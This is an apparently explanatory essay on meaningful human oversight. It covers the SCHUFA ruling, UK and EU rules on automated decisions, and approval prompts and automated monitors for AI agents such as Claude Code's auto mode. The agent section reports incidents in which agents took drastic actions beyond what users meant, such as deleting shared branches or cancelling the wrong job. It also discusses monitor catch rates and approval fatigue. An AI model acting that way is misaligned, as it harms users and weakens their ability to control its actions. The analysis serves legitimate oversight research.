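After a lender refused her a loan, a German woman asked the credit agency SCHUFA what it knew about her. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described in broad terms how it calculates scores. It would not say which facts it had used or how much each counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

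A SCHUFA score estimates how likely someone is to meet a commitment such as repaying a loan. A score of 85.96% implies that about one in seven similar people would fail to pay. A bank could weigh that against the applicant's income and savings, or it could refuse everyone below a certain score. If it simply applied a cutoff, it would add about as little to the decision as the Australian officials who approve aged care funding but can't choose a different level.

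### The SCHUFA ruling

The woman, called OQ in the court papers, complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint. She then went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whether SCHUFA had itself made an automated decision about her by producing the score.

Whether a person really decided is a legal question under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from assessing human behaviour by automated processing alone.

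Article 22's three exceptions allow an organisation to make a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. It also held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score was too low.

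They also worried that a gap in the law would leave OQ without an explanation she had a right to. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain anything, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. In a later case in February 2025, the CJEU also restricted SCHUFA's other defence, trade secrecy. Rijo reports that a company can no longer refuse an explanation just by claiming a trade secret, but must put the claim to a regulator or court.

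The CJEU's test is close to a test of whether a score is final in practice. But a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score may still have considered each application, if low scorers are usually bad risks. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports a more revealing detail of the Wiesbaden court's finding, that a low score almost always led to a refusal even when the loan otherwise looked worthwhile.

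A regulator could look for the same pattern in a bank's records. Suppose a bank refuses 20% of applicants who score just above 90%, but 95% of those who score just below it. The two groups should be almost equally creditworthy, so most of the refusals in the lower-scoring group must be due to a cut-off. If the bank had weighed the score against everything else, refusals would have risen gradually as scores fell.

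The legal scholar Nathan Genicot, writing in Verfassungsblog, welcomed the ruling but pointed out that the same score can be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does. That is awkward for credit agencies, which must tell people about automated decisions before processing their data, when they may not know how their customers will use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. He also points to the United States, where agencies must disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how lenders use the scores.

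### Enforcement and the problem of proof

European regulators have since applied the ruling to other companies. In one Austrian case, the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft confirmed an online applicant's contract, then rejected the application about a minute later. The data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no person had taken part in the rejection, which depended on a score from the credit agency KSV1870.

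According to datenschutz notizen, a German privacy law blog, the authority ruled in September 2025 that both companies had made automated decisions. The energy supplier, which had turned the applicant away, could keep its automated process under the exception for contracts, although the authority reprimanded it for explaining too little. KSV1870, which had supplied the score, had no contract with the applicant, no legal authorisation and no consent. The authority therefore banned it from calculating scores about the applicant for use in automated decisions unless the applicant agreed.

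In the same month, Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company €492,000 for giving standard replies to customers who asked why their credit card applications had been automatically rejected. Neither regulator required a person to review every application, so these cases did more for people's right to an explanation than for human review.

In a much larger case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending drivers' accounts when Uber suspected fraud or customers rated them poorly, and for closing accounts permanently if low ratings persisted. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*,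 called it the second-largest penalty under European privacy law. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine. Even the temporary suspensions fell under Article 22 because drivers lost their income from Uber while suspended, so a company can't escape the article by calling an automated suspension provisional.

In Germany, people who sue SCHUFA have had mixed results, because the CJEU left national courts to work out how strongly a particular lender relied on a score. PayTechLaw describes the position about two years after the ruling:

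| Court | Date | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Leipzig Regional Court | May 2024 | An abstract risk that the score determines decisions is enough |
| Munich Higher Regional Court | February 2025 | The claimant must show that the score determined a specific decision |
| Bamberg Regional Court | March 2025 | Lenders' paid use of the score and letters from banks were enough; €1,000 in damages |
| Bayreuth Regional Court | April 2025 | The court presumes that the score determines decisions unless SCHUFA proves otherwise; €3,000 in damages |
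| Nuremberg Higher Regional Court | June 2025 | The claimant must show that the score determined a specific decision |

SCHUFA announced that it would appeal the three regional court judgments. The higher courts have a reasonable point, since German law requires lenders to consider income and assets as well as a score, at least for larger loans. But the claimant can't see how the bank reached its decision or how it treated other applicants. Requiring her to provide specific proof repeats Robodebt's mistake of making people disprove a calculation they could not see. The Bayreuth approach seems fairer, because it puts the burden on a company that can ask its customers how they use the score.

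Both sets of rules may change. German legislators have been working on an explicit legal basis for credit scoring, which would let agencies rely on the exception for decisions that a law authorises. At EU level, the European Commission has tried to move away from reading Article 22 as a prohibition, as Rijo notes. Its November 2025 proposal would instead list the circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and would let a company automate a decision about a contract even if a person could have made it. The EU's member states agreed their position on the wider package of data protection changes on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Four days later, the European Parliament still had no position, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Until the member states and Parliament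 agree, Article 22 applies as it stands.

### Britain's four safeguards

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. An organisation may now make significant decisions by automated means alone if it offers certain safeguards. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive information such as a person's health or ethnicity.

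The new law defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" in the taking of it. The definition has different consequences on each side of the Channel. If a European bank's review turns out to be a formality, the decision may be illegal. In Britain the same finding usually means that the bank owes the customer the four safeguards in Article 22C. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator at the time, explained them in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making:

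| Safeguard | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|
| Information | Explain this decision about this person, including which factors contributed and whether another organisation's data influenced it |
| Representations | Let the person give their side and supply facts the system missed |
| Human intervention | On request, have somebody review the decision who can change it |
| Contesting | Provide a way to challenge the decision, and tell people about it |

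The organisation normally has one month to respond, or three if the request is complex. For a refused loan, the ICO suggests telling the customer which data the system used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system found. SCHUFA gave OQ nothing that specific. Robodebt's letters would not have met this standard either.

All four safeguards operate after the decision, and three of them help only people who respond. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an automated system wrongly refuses 1,000 people, one in ten of them asks for a review, and reviewers correct 80% of those cases. The reviews would help 80 people. A reviewer who saw every case beforehand and caught only 30% of the errors would help 300. Review on request does let the affected person supply new evidence. It also produces fewer wrongful overrides, since hardly anyone asks for a review of a decision in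 their favour. But it is a poor substitute for checking decisions beforehand if few people use it, and a rejected job applicant may have little reason to spend a month arguing with an employer.

### The regulator's test of meaningful involvement

The ICO distinguishes human intervention, which happens after an automated decision, from human involvement, which happens while somebody is still making it. Only the second can stop a decision from being solely automated. EU regulators had already said in 2017 that the involvement must be more than "a token review", but that leaves an employer guessing what else to do. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO gives a fuller answer. The person should

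- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The ICO expects the reviewer to be meaningfully involved in every decision about a person, before it takes effect. Spot checks don't count, because nobody reviews the cases outside the sample. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count either. A manager is meaningfully involved if an automated clock flags an employee's repeated lateness and the manager reviews the attendance record before deciding to issue a warning.

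The Australian aged care system would quickly fail these criteria, but they are less useful for judging workload. None of the five covers the time a reviewer has, although a trained reviewer with full authority and 15 seconds per case will catch very little. The ICO calls the list non-exhaustive, so the final version could add a criterion for time.

The draft may also not cover some simple software. The ICO does not count a system as making a decision if it only applies a rule a person has already set, as when a shop's till rejects a type of payment card. Robodebt's software also applied a fixed rule. The ICO would probably still treat a benefit calculation as an automated decision, since one of its examples is a system that works out who is entitled to a benefit, although that system uses profiling. The final guidance would help by saying plainly that it covers a bad rule applied to someone's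 personal records.

The guidance was not final as of mid-November 2026. The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May, and the Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). The new body's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising from 13 November, still lists the guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". The articles are in force, so employers and lenders must comply with them even though the guidance is unfinished. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

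### A recruiter and a ranked list

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO talked to more than 30 employers about the software they use to sort job applications. It concluded in *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026) that many employers who use such tools are probably making solely automated decisions. Most had believed that their tools only supported decisions, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The employers volunteered to talk and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding is weak evidence of how common the problem is across the country. Employers who agree to discuss their hiring with a regulator may well be more careful than the rest.

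Another law firm, Browne Jacobson, describes the usual mistake, which is to assume that a decision counts as human because a recruiter looks at the shortlist at some point. Suppose that 400 people apply for a job and software ranks them. A recruiter reads the top 20 applications, invites eight people to an interview and clicks a button to reject everyone else. The ICO's draft criteria give two different results:

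| Criterion | The top 20 | The other 380 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews the decision in time | Yes, before inviting anyone | No, she never opens the applications |
| Can influence the outcome | Yes | Only if she looks further down the list |
| Has authority to change it | Yes | Yes |
| Understands the system | If the employer has trained her | If the employer has trained her |
| Considers the relevant data | Yes | No, she knows only that they ranked lower |

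For the 380, the software made the decision and the recruiter carried it out. If she had approved the whole list unread, the same would be true of all 400. This case is easy to miss because she did careful work on the applications she saw, and because employers tend to think of hiring as choosing people, even though most applicants are rejected.

At two minutes each, reading the other 380 applications would take nearly 13 hours, and the employer bought the software to avoid that work. In Britain, the employer can legally let the software reject people if it tells them so, explains the factors that counted against them and offers a review to anyone who asks. In the EU, it would also have to fit one of the exceptions in Article 22. Consent is a difficult one to rely on, since an applicant who needs a job can hardly refuse. In either place, the employer should stop describing the rejections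 as human decisions.

The ICO also found that employers who involve people meaningfully need to do so consistently for everyone at the same stage. A recruiter who advances a low-ranked applicant because she recognises the name of a university may have made a better decision about that applicant, but the other low-ranked applicants did not get the same chance.

Spot checks don't satisfy the test, but they are still worth doing because they can give the employer its first estimate of how many good applicants the software is turning away. If the recruiter reads 60 of the 380 rejected applications, chosen at random, and finds three people she would have wanted to interview, that suggests about 19 such people in the whole group. With a sample this small, the true number could be anywhere from about four to 50.

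### What Article 14 asks of designers

A reviewer can do only what the system allows. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a separate law from the GDPR, therefore requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring, credit scoring, policing and public benefits.

Human overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laws rarely name a psychological effect and require engineers to address it.

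But awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias, as the students in the 1999 flight simulation showed. A company might try to satisfy Article 14 with a training slide about the bias. It could probably reduce the bias more by displaying the evidence next to the score, or by making outputs no harder to reject than to accept. The Act's general requirement of effective oversight could support a demand for such measures, but Article 14 doesn't name them or set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

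For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 bars an organisation from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. A second check helps, but if the software has matched the wrong person because two faces look alike, the same resemblance may mislead both checkers.

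Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The support requirement could be read to include enough time.

These duties do not apply yet. Those for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Member states gave the amendment their final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Until December 2027, an EU recruiter can use Article 22 to judge whether her review counts, but the AI Act does not require the software's maker to build a system she can review.

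### Green's objection, and who gets the blame

The scholar Ben Green thinks that laws like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that the policies share an untested assumption that people can do this job, and the evidence he reviewed suggested that people mostly can't. If so, the requirement creates a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a system that is too unreliable or contentious to run by itself, and answer critics by saying that a person makes the final decision.

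Article 22 also gives organisations an incentive to add a human reviewer, which supports his argument. An organisation that makes solely automated decisions must give people an explanation, a human review on request and a chance to contest the result. If it adds a reviewer whom a regulator accepts as meaningful, those duties no longer apply. An affected person could therefore lose the right to challenge a decision and gain only a review that changes almost nothing. The definition of meaningful involvement therefore matters a great deal, and the ICO (2026) cites worrying evidence that organisations apply it inconsistently.

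Even a strict definition would not fully answer Green's objection. Most of the doctors who missed planted errors in AI-drafted messages would have come close to passing the British test, since they reviewed each draft before sending it and had full authority to rewrite it. The test establishes that a reviewer was in a position to decide, but none of its five criteria requires anyone to check whether she catches mistakes.

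Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad, though. It fits poorly with the cases of Allegheny County and Colorado, where child welfare workers had evidence besides the risk score and were free to act on it. Human oversight seems to work in some jobs and fail in others, and a law that requires it everywhere ignores this difference.

A second worry is that a reviewer with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the organisation that built or bought it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

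The response to Robert Dillon's arrest shows how this can happen. The sheriff's office that supplied the face recognition system blamed the officer who used the result. If the allegations are true, the officer deserves much of that blame, but a supplier could also blame a reviewer who only missed an error that most people would miss. The recruiter in the earlier example would have 392 rejections recorded under her name, 380 of them for people whose applications she had never opened.

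Data protection law directs its penalties at organisations. The Dutch authority fined Uber and did not pursue an employee for failing to stop the suspensions. An employer can still discipline a reviewer, and an affected person can sometimes sue one, as Dillon is suing two officers. A reviewer who expects to be blamed may also do the job worse. If agreeing with the system is easier to defend than overruling it, she has a reason to agree even when she thinks it is wrong.

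### Testing oversight before relying on it

Green's remedy is to require a government agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the kind of human oversight it proposes works. The public would then get to review and approve that justification. Private employers and lenders could meet at least the requirement for evidence.

The evidence could come from planted errors, as in the test of doctors' drafts, with the pass mark set in advance. Suppose that an organisation promises that review will bring the error rate down from *e* to a target *t*. If reviewers spoil a share *f* of the correct outputs, then the share of errors they need to catch is

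$$c \ge 1-\frac{t-(1-e)f}{e}$$

If a system is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers wrongly change 2% of its correct outputs, they would have to catch at least 68% of its errors to halve the error rate. If they caught only a third, as the doctors did, the error rate would fall to about 8.5%. An organisation that had calculated this beforehand would know that its promise depended on reviewers catching about twice the share of errors that those doctors caught.

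A law could require such a test without prescribing a method. A regulator could ask for the catch rate, the wrongful override rate and the conditions under which the organisation measured them, including how long reviewers had for each case. Faking these figures would be harder than writing a job description that gives the reviewer "full authority".

There are good objections to testing reviewers. They may try harder than usual if they know about the test, and both they and the system may change later, so one test at the start would not be enough. Small employers can't easily run experiments, although the companies that sell them the software could. In some cases people can't agree on the right answer. For example, it is much easier to plant an error in a medical message than to say which of two applicants an employer should have interviewed.

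People may also value human review for reasons other than how many errors it catches. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain herself to another person, even one who is no more accurate than the software. That is a good argument for offering human intervention on request and for hearing people before a decision is made. But it doesn't justify telling the public that a reviewer makes a system safe when nobody has checked whether that is true.

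If reviewers fail the test, the organisation could give them more time or better evidence and test them again, limit the system to cases where they do well, or decide not to use it. Where the law allows automated decisions, it could instead admit that its decisions are automated and spend its money on accurate outputs, clear explanations and a good appeals process. For some highly accurate systems, this may serve people better than a weak review.

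Testing would also make it harder for employers to scapegoat reviewers. If an employer's own records show that trained reviewers miss two-thirds of errors under the conditions it set, it can't convincingly blame an individual reviewer for missing one.

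## AI agents that ask for approval before acting

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps by operating other software, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. It proposes an action, such as sending an email, paying for an order or deleting files, and carries it out as soon as the user approves. Nobody tests users before they approve these actions, whereas an employer can test its reviewers before relying on them.

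In most of the earlier cases, another step had to follow after the reviewer agreed with the output. A judge had to sign the warrant for Robert Dillon's arrest, and a social worker had to visit a family with a high risk score. A doctor who sends an AI-drafted message is closer to an agent's user, but makes one decision per message. A programmer whose agent asks before every step may have to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

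### Buying a kettle

OpenAI's dots are personal agents that keep working between conversations. They launched in September 2026 on plans more expensive than ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. On 2 December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that Plus subscribers could use them too. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reported that Plus users in the United States also got ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent buy things with the user's approval. The steps below follow Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*.

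Suppose a woman who has already added her card asks her dot to replace a broken kettle for less than $60. The dot searches several shops, chooses a kettle and puts it in a basket. She then sees a prompt showing the item, the total and the card to be charged. If she ignores it, the dot doesn't buy the kettle. To approve the purchase, she uses a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, and the software records what she allowed the dot to buy. The payment network then issues a token to use in place of her card, with its own number, security code and expiry date. The shop takes payment with the token, so neither the shop nor the dot sees her real card details.

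The fingerprint is good evidence that she approved the purchase herself, but not that she read the prompt. Reading it might not have helped. If the dot picked a kettle built for European voltage, the name, price and card could all look right. Her card still covers eligible disputes, such as a defective item, but this kettle isn't defective, so she would probably depend on the shop's return policy. A prompt that lists only the item, total and card doesn't include that policy.

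### When an agent has to ask

How often an agent asks depends largely on its settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four for the apps that people connect to their accounts, though not every account or app offers all of them:

| Setting | When ChatGPT asks |
|---|---|
| Always ask | Before reading information or changing anything |
| Allow read actions | Before changing anything |
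| Allow low-risk actions | Before some higher-risk actions; it may refuse others |
| Allow all actions | Never, for the actions it supports |

Asking every time gives the user the most chances to stop a mistake and the most interruptions. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes a compromise close to the second row. The company's agent, Work, stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system.

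A product that asks only about risky actions needs a definition of risk. OpenAI says an action may need more review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo, and its examples include sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase. How big an action looks is a poor guide to how hard it is to undo. Nobody can take back a two-line email sent to the wrong person, but if an agent rewrote an entire report, the user could restore the old version in seconds. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) repeats OpenAI's example of a dot that noticed its user had forgotten to invoice a publication. It prepared the invoice unprompted, since a mistake in a draft would do no harm, and sent it only after he approved.

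A standing permission lets an AI agent take future actions without asking again. On some prompts, ChatGPT users can choose "Always allow" instead of "Allow once", so a person considering one request can approve many others she hasn't seen. OpenAI doesn't offer this choice for actions that need additional safety review. Standing permissions can also be less obvious. When a user lets a dot sign in to a website, the dot stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026).

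OpenAI expects people to eventually hand purchases over entirely to their agents, within limits on spending, categories or dates. The big advantage of a spending limit over an approval prompt is that it works even when nobody is paying attention. If the woman in Ohio capped her dot at $200 a month, bad purchases could cost her no more than that, but no similar cap exists for the harm an email could do.

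Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask before running commands or changing files. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which software makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. The agent can read and search files freely, and it can edit files inside the project because the programmer can inspect and reverse those edits later. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to a second AI model, which allows or blocks them. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the programmer. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the programmer has to approve actions manually again. The programmer has mostly moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, since actions now go ahead unless something stops them.

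### What a 97% approval rate hides

Anthropic made this change partly because users were approving nearly everything. They accepted 93% of prompts according to its earlier account, and 97% by August 2026. Many had stopped answering prompts. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for commands. Some of these rules looked narrow but weren't, such as permission to run any Python program, which could delete files or send data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

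A 97% approval rate, like other high rates of agreement, could result from excellent review or from no review at all. Suppose that two programmers each see 1,000 prompts, ten of them for dangerous commands, and each approves 97%. One rejects all ten dangerous commands, plus 20 harmless ones that she doesn't want. The other rejects 30 harmless commands and approves all ten dangerous ones.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests, and takes this as a sign that they look harder at plans. That seems likely, but people also have more reasons to reject a plan. They may want something else, and once they have approved a plan, most of the commands that follow from it should be fine.

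To measure attention directly, Anthropic commissioned a test with planted errors, like the one for doctors' drafts. Partway through a coding session, the test changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

The testers also tended to miss the same dangerous commands as auto mode. Auto mode let 116 through, and the testers caught six of them. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. Requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

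Anthropic was studying its own product, which it wanted people to adopt. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the 13.6% catch rate is so low that human review would still look poor if the true rate were considerably higher. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences between the users and their tasks may explain part of that gap.

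All of these figures come from programming. A person buying a kettle may be better at judging an approval prompt, because she knows what she wanted and needs no technical knowledge to understand it.

### Asking too often and asking too rarely

People who see too many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The drop is large, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click through prompts from the start.

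Fewer prompts could therefore stop more mistakes. Let *s* be the share of dangerous actions that the product asks about, and *c* the user's catch rate. The user then stops a share

$$s \times c$$

of all dangerous actions. With a prompt for everything, *s* is 100%, but *c* might fall to 5%, so she stops 5 in every 100. If the product asks about only 70% of the dangerous actions, but rarely enough to keep *c* at 17%, she stops about 12. On these numbers, asking selectively is better as long as the product asks about at least 29% of the dangerous actions. But she still misses 88 of the 100, so a product that relies on her attention alone will be unsafe at any number of prompts.

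Asking too rarely also causes problems, because the agent then has to guess what the user would have agreed to. A single question would have settled what the user meant in two examples that Anthropic adapted from its incident log. One user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, though the user might have meant only the copies on one computer. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

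Auto mode is meant to block actions like these, but an early version missed 17% of 52 real examples. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for instance by counting a general request to tidy up as permission for a drastic way of doing it. The same version rarely interrupted ordinary work, blocking 0.4% of 10,000 actions by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

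### Whether overseeing makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue in their August 2026 paper that "oversight degrades the overseer", which is a stronger claim than that people get tired. An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while judging the agent's steps, and the agent produces plans and actions faster than she can follow them, so she starts to rely on shortcuts. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The user also gets out of practice at the work itself, as in Bainbridge's irony of automation.

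The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Companies often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, the company may record that approval as a success, and later versions may produce plans that are even easier to skim. This danger is plausible, but the paper presents it as a hypothesis.

The argument combines a loss of attention, which can set in within an afternoon and pass by the next morning, with a loss of skill, which happens over months and isn't reversed by a night's sleep. The two need different remedies. Anthropic's test supports the claim about attention. The evidence that overseeing agents erodes skill is weaker, since much of it comes from other kinds of automation, self-reports and early studies of tasks such as essay writing. Allegheny County's junior call screeners, who had always worked with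 a risk score, caught scores that were too low about as well as senior screeners did.

Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies, including these:

| Remedy | What it would mean for someone approving an agent's actions |
|---|---|
| Committing first | Record your own decision before seeing the agent's proposal |
| Action gating | Confirm a consequential step explicitly, perhaps by choosing between options |
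| Bounded autonomy | Decide in advance what the agent may do without asking |
| Batch review | Check a finished piece of work as a whole, with the changes marked |
| Automated checks | Let software test whatever needs no judgement |
| Planted errors | Take a break or retrain after missing a known mistake |
| Breaks and rotation | Stop or change tasks before attention fades |
| Practice without AI | Regularly do the underlying task yourself |
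| Separate roles | Have somebody approve the work who doesn't benefit from it |

They don't test any of these. Automated checks have the best result so far, in Anthropic's experiment. That experiment used a planted error to measure attention, but nobody has shown that telling people which planted errors they missed would make them more careful with agents. Committing first, a form of cognitive forcing, had mixed results with doctors and members of the public. The case for breaks, rotation and batch review rests on research into other kinds of work. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that breaks might help, but Anthropic didn't test them.

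Many of the remedies suit a company better than a person at home. The woman in Ohio has no colleague to take over her shift or to approve the kettle she wants. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some remedies also have drawbacks at work. An employer could use records of how long people spend on each review to judge their performance, and staff might then learn to wait a few seconds before clicking.

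They consider the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for users to judge, while an agent takes actions that users have to authorise in the middle of a plan. This fairly explains why the job is harder with agents, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt, and programmers have already adapted in a way by switching off the approval prompts.

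### Eight tutors and a better interface

A better interface might keep reviewers engaged for longer. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months while they oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor read at least five of its completed conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The tutors found this repetitive, but their main complaint was that they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything.

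In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other and send messages to students. Tutors also received comments on their feedback, and the researchers rewrote the assistant's instructions once to reflect what the tutors had said.

The tutors liked choosing which conversations to read, and sharing them created a sense of community. All but one reported a greater sense of mastery, but they still doubted whether their work had any effect. They had used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the study didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught, so it can't show that they became better reviewers.

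It also didn't test approval prompts, where a user sees at once that her approval has an effect. She may still share some of the tutors' frustration, because when she rejects a command she rarely learns whether it would have done any damage. Faas and colleagues think that a person who routinely approves everything provides no oversight. Reviewing afterwards lets people choose where to look, and nobody could have followed all 2,493 of the assistant's interactions live. For an agent, this is a sensible way to check work that the user can still reverse, such as edits to a program, but it comes too late to stop a payment or an email.

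The tutors also gave contradictory feedback because nobody had decided how much help the assistant should give, a question no interface can settle. Likewise, an office that lets agents email customers needs to decide what the agents may promise before it asks staff to approve the messages.

### What a useful prompt shows

When an agent does need to ask, the user should be able to judge the action from the prompt. "Clean up old branches?" tells a programmer almost nothing she didn't already know. An invented prompt for the same action could include:

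| What she needs to know | What the prompt could show |
|---|---|
| The exact action | Delete these 14 branches from the team's server |
| Its effect | Three contain work that nobody has merged into the main program |
| Whether she can undo it | Only if somebody has kept a copy |
| Alternatives | Delete only the copies on this computer, or keep those three |
| Independent evidence | The server's own record of who last changed each branch, and when |

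The last row matters because an agent that has misunderstood the task will probably describe it wrongly too. If it has mistaken a colleague's branch for an abandoned one, it will call the branch abandoned in its summary. The server's record doesn't depend on the agent's understanding, so it will still show that the colleague changed the branch yesterday.

Anthropic applied the same principle to its automated checker, which sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier steps. When the company included both, the checker did worse on the test of real mistakes. Explanations may also make people worse at checking, since Warren and colleagues' participants checked fewer sources when given written explanations. But without the results of earlier steps, the checker can't tell whether the agent got a job number from the server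 or made it up. An approval prompt can avoid this problem by taking facts straight from the server or, for the kettle, by copying the voltage and return policy from the shop's page.

A programmer could read an approval prompt like the one in the table a few times a day, but not before every command. Such prompts are practical only if the product lets routine, reversible actions go ahead without asking.
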